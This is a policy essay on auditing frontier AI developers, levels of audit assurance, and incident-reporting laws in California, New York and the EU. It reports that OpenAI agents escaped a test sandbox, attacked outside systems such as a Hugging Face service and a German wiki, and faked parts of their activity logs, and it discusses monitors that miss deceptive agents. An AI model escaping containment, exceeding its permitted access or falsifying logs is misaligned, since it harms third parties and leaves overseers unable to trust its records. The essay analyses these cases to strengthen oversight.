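| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | Example of what it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Testers found no sign that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything the company hides |
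| 2. Moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings, test logs, records of computing use, interviews across the company | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own rule for release | Problems in whatever the auditors did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, relevant internal messages, and authority to examine anything | The company made no secret training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
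| 4. Very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company kept to an agreed limit even if it tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The costs are rough estimates. In a chemical plant, a first-level auditor would read the testing procedure and test a valve or two. A second-level auditor would compare a sample of the signed test records with the control system's log. A third-level auditor could watch every valve move as it happened, and a fourth-level auditor would also check that nobody had tampered with the log.

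Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second for the leading companies. They thought the second would be feasible by mid-2026 and the other two perhaps in 2027, if serious investment began soon. The access OpenAI promised to four outside organisations in November looks closest to the second level, although how close depends on what those organisations can examine and publish.

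The proposal calls for auditing the whole company because a true finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might test the public chatbot thoroughly and never see an internal research model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was one it had never released, so a flawless audit of its public products could have missed the danger completely. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily, and often unintentionally, focus on what is simplest to examine instead of what is riskiest. Audits would then have the same bias as enforcement toward problems that are easy to prove.

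### Why a chimney is easier to audit

In Gujarat the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant, but AI auditors have few agreed standards, and a developer's own framework may be too vague to violate. Re-checks are also weaker without agreed standards. Scores depend on the testers' tools and effort, so a different result wouldn't show that the first team had lied. Re-checks should work better for narrower facts, such as whether a saved copy of the model gets the score the company reported when given the same test and tools.

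Confidentiality is another obstacle, because an audit can expose a company's defences to thieves and its training methods to rivals. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few auditors could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The public would get a summary, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would get the full report. This seems workable, since financial auditors and potential buyers of companies already see much confidential material. But the auditor's independence matters more when the public sees only a summary, because readers have to trust the auditor about evidence they can't check.

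A thorough audit needs specialists in AI testing, computer security, biology and corporate governance. Few people can do this work, and presumably many of them could earn more at the companies they would audit. The proposal would let auditors from different organisations form teams. It would also require waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and create an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. That body would do some of the work that the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

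Models also change between audits, and a company can alter a model's instructions, give it a new tool or relax a filter within days of an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds.

When access is voluntary, the company can also choose what reviewers examine. According to Mission Local, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, investigate the Hugging Face attack, but the review covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the relevant safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. They still discovered a good deal, including that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Reviewers with inside access have also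 found weaknesses in how a developer monitors its own agents.

### When a company has to report on itself

A reporting duty can produce evidence without an auditor. Failing to report is also a violation in itself, and it is easier to prove than the original failure. If the authority learns of an incident some other way, it has to show only that the law covered the incident, when the company learned of it, and that no report arrived. It does not have to show that the company's safeguards were inadequate.

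The usefulness of a reporting duty depends on which incidents the law covers. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the law's four categories require actual harm, starting with bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

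Arnold and Llerena applied the fourth category to the Hugging Face attack soon after OpenAI disclosed it. They were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because nobody had yet said whether the agents hid their actions. The later finding about faked logs makes deception easier to argue. Arnold and Llerena thought the exception for tests might not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an escape. But KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena considered catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy, since the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

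Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports.

Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that the law makes reporting depend on facts that often can't be known without an investigation, such as whether an incident involved deception or revealed a greater catastrophic risk. The point of a report is to start that investigation. They would require a short report of any incident that was unexpected, showed advanced ability in a dangerous field or exposed a security failure, whether or not it hurt anyone. The state could then demand details of the cases that worried it. The law currently requires reports to contain little more than a date and a brief summary.

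New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so the attack would raise the same doubts there. New York has a shorter reporting deadline, 72 hours according to Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*, but that makes little difference to an incident that falls outside the definition.

### The same attack under European law

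The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. DLA Piper (2025) lists the harms that make an incident serious, including death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The firm notes that many of these terms are undefined or vague.

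| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Is harm necessary? | Yes, except for some cases of deception | Generally yes, though the code also covers cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 5 days for cybersecurity breaches, 15 for other serious harm |
| Models not yet released | Covered | Doubtful |
| The Hugging Face attack | Below the threshold, according to a state official | Reportable, according to two legal scholars |

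Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable in Europe but that similar ones in future may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about it. The reporting duty begins only when a model reaches the market, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. GPT-5.6 Sol, the less capable of the models involved, may have met that condition because OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June. An attack by unreleased models alone might not be reportable.

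The Act also exempts research and testing before release. According to MLex (2026), the exemption does not cover real-world tests, but it is unclear what happens when a model leaves a closed test and attacks real systems. This matters because the EU is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the inquiry as the first enforcement test of the rules.

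OpenAI has reported incidents to Europe unevenly, perhaps partly for this reason. It filed a report about agents that hijacked a German wiki, although nobody has explained which obligation that report was meeting. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI about another incident, known as "RubyGems", but had received no formal report. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported.

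### Three months in Australia

The delay in telling Australia's government about the Medicare breach lasted from June to September. SB 53 would not have guaranteed an earlier warning even if the breach had met the law's definition of a reportable incident, because it requires developers to report to Californian authorities, not to the owner of the system their model broke into.

The deadline also runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. If OpenAI did not know about the breach for part of those three months, that part does not count toward the deadline. A company that monitors its agents badly will discover incidents late, or never, and so has more time to report them than a careful competitor. A reporting deadline therefore has to be paired with a separate duty to look for incidents.

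SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But Arnold and Llerena warn that when a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum for that assessment, companies have a reason to make it less rigorous or skip it.

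The public will see little of this. According to CalMatters (2025), nobody can obtain the incident reports through a public records request. The state shares them with the legislature and the governor, sometimes with parts removed. One decent reason for the secrecy is that a report might describe a flaw that other attackers could use.

### What an employee can safely say

Employees can reveal what a company has kept from its auditors and the state. But the "enhanced whistleblower protections" described in *SB 53* (2025), a legislative analysis, ended up covering only staff who work on safety risks.

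SB 53 also limits which disclosures it protects. A covered employee must reasonably believe that the company poses a catastrophic danger or has broken the Act. Someone at OpenAI who noticed the irregular activity in May would have had to decide whether a few wandering agents amounted to either. The threshold that kept the Hugging Face attack out of the state's records may therefore also discourage the people who could report such an attack sooner.

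The law protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but its list omits independent auditors. That is a strange gap if audits will rely on interviews with staff. An engineer who tells a visiting auditor that nobody reads the monitoring alerts may have to depend on California's general employment law for protection. Brundage and colleagues go much further, proposing bounties at their highest level of assurance for people who reveal theft or undisclosed computing.

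### What California has enacted and what it has only proposed

California has considered mandatory AI audits several times. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required annual audits by outsiders. A 2025 draft of SB 53 also included an audit requirement, delayed to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly's *SB 53*. The final version dropped the requirement. After the summer's attacks, Newsom signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026, and in November his administration recommended going further.

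| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main effect | Must developers have an audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Enacted | The state writes criteria for "independent verification organisations" by January 2028 | No |
| AB 1405 | Enacted | The state registers AI auditors, and from January 2029 unregistered ones may not do the audits it covers | No |
| November recommendations | Proposed | The state sets safety standards and requires independent verification | Yes, if they become law |

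SB 813 gives the state a way to recognise competent auditors. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) directs a state agency to consider auditors' expertise, methods and independence, and to write procedures for suspending auditors that mislead the agency or have conflicts of interest. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary framework. If an AI system later harms someone, a court may consider that the developer had an audit, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

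An earlier version of the bill offered developers far more. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), it would have given them civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a private body had certified. Developers would then have had a strong incentive to find a lenient certifier, the same incentive that corrupted the audits in Gujarat.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors themselves. According to the official digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor must give the client a signed statement that the audit followed the law's rules. An auditor may not seek a job with the client during the audit, or take on an audit if some other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It also may not punish its employees for whistleblowing, which gives some protection to a junior auditor whose boss wants a softer finding. The agency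 can remove offenders from the register and refer them to the attorney general.

The public will be able to report misconduct by auditors, but complaints are unlikely to catch the most harmful kind, which is excessive leniency. The client sees an auditor's work most closely and seldom complains that the auditor was too lenient.

The November recommendations would change much more. California Governor Newsom proposes that the state, instead of each company, set the basic standards, and that independent testers check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident and prepare verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could limit AI that designs its own successors and, in an emergency, order a shutdown. Newsom has told agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405, but the legislature would have to act to make audits compulsory.

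Mandatory verification might also shift the burden of proof to developers. American regulators got Volkswagen to explain its emissions by refusing to approve the next year's cars. If a developer needed a verifier's approval before releasing a model, it too would have to explain a suspicious result or lose sales.

### Cost, capture and false assurance

Audits may not cost enough to trouble the largest developers. SB 53's main duties begin at $500 million in yearly revenue, and a $1 million audit would be 0.2 per cent of that. The safeguards that auditors look for can cost much more. OpenAI said its stronger controls had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). One expert quoted in the same article suggested that the stricter rules OpenAI now wants could protect its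 lead, because smaller rivals would struggle to afford them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the register would also cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year.

Capture is a more serious objection, since California has so far adopted little of what worked in Gujarat. SB 813 lets a developer choose and pay its verifier. It sensibly forbids any payment that depends on the result, but a verifier that hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer. The law has no random assignment, no central fund and no repeat tests by a second team. It lets the state withdraw a verifier's status, but Gujarat's regulator already had that power when 29 per cent of audits were false. The Brundage proposal requires funding from someone other than the developer only at the third level and above.

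Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought a law that covered only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". A weak audit can do the same. Suppose one developer in five has a serious hidden weakness, and a short audit finds it 30 per cent of the time. After a clean result, the chance that a developer has such a weakness falls only from 20 to 15 per cent. If the audit finds 90 per cent of weaknesses, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. Headlines could report that the company "passed its audit" in both cases, which is a good reason to publish the level of assurance with the result.

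Auditors could also end up measuring whatever is easy to measure. They can score a model on 100 hacking tasks in a week, but they may need months to learn whether managers listen to the safety team. If the state rewards the score, the audit becomes another way for companies to appear compliant without improving safety.

### What a signature can prove

An authority can make hidden failures easier to prove by requiring developers to make precise claims. If the law requires "adequate" monitoring of training runs, the state has to establish what adequate means and then show that the company's whole system fell short. If an executive must instead sign a statement that the company monitored every training run above a certain size from January to March, a log from a single unmonitored run is enough to prove the statement false. The log could come from an auditor, an employee or a victim, and the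 state doesn't have to prove that the gap was dangerous.

The signature also makes a particular person answerable. Since 2002, American chief executives have had to certify their companies' financial reports, and one who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. SB 53 lets each developer choose how precise its promises are, so a signed statement will work only if the state sets its wording.

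Even a well-written statement deters nobody if the log is never disclosed, so random checks must back it up. The penalty must also exceed what the company saves by lying. If full monitoring costs $20 million a year and the fine for a false statement is $1 million, a company that cares only about money will sign and skip the monitoring, even if it is certain to be caught. A lawsuit like California's current one could raise the penalty considerably.

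An executive may also prefer not to know. SB 53 excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, so someone who never asks awkward questions has a possible defence. The law could require the signer to state what checks they made, a claim an investigator could test.

A statement can also be true while the danger remains. The company may have monitored every run with software that misses a clever agent, or sent the alerts to an inbox that nobody opens. The auditor's signature under AB 1405 likewise certifies that the audit followed the rules, not that the system is safe. At the chemical plant, a manager could truthfully sign that staff had tested every valve in March, and one of them could still stick in April.
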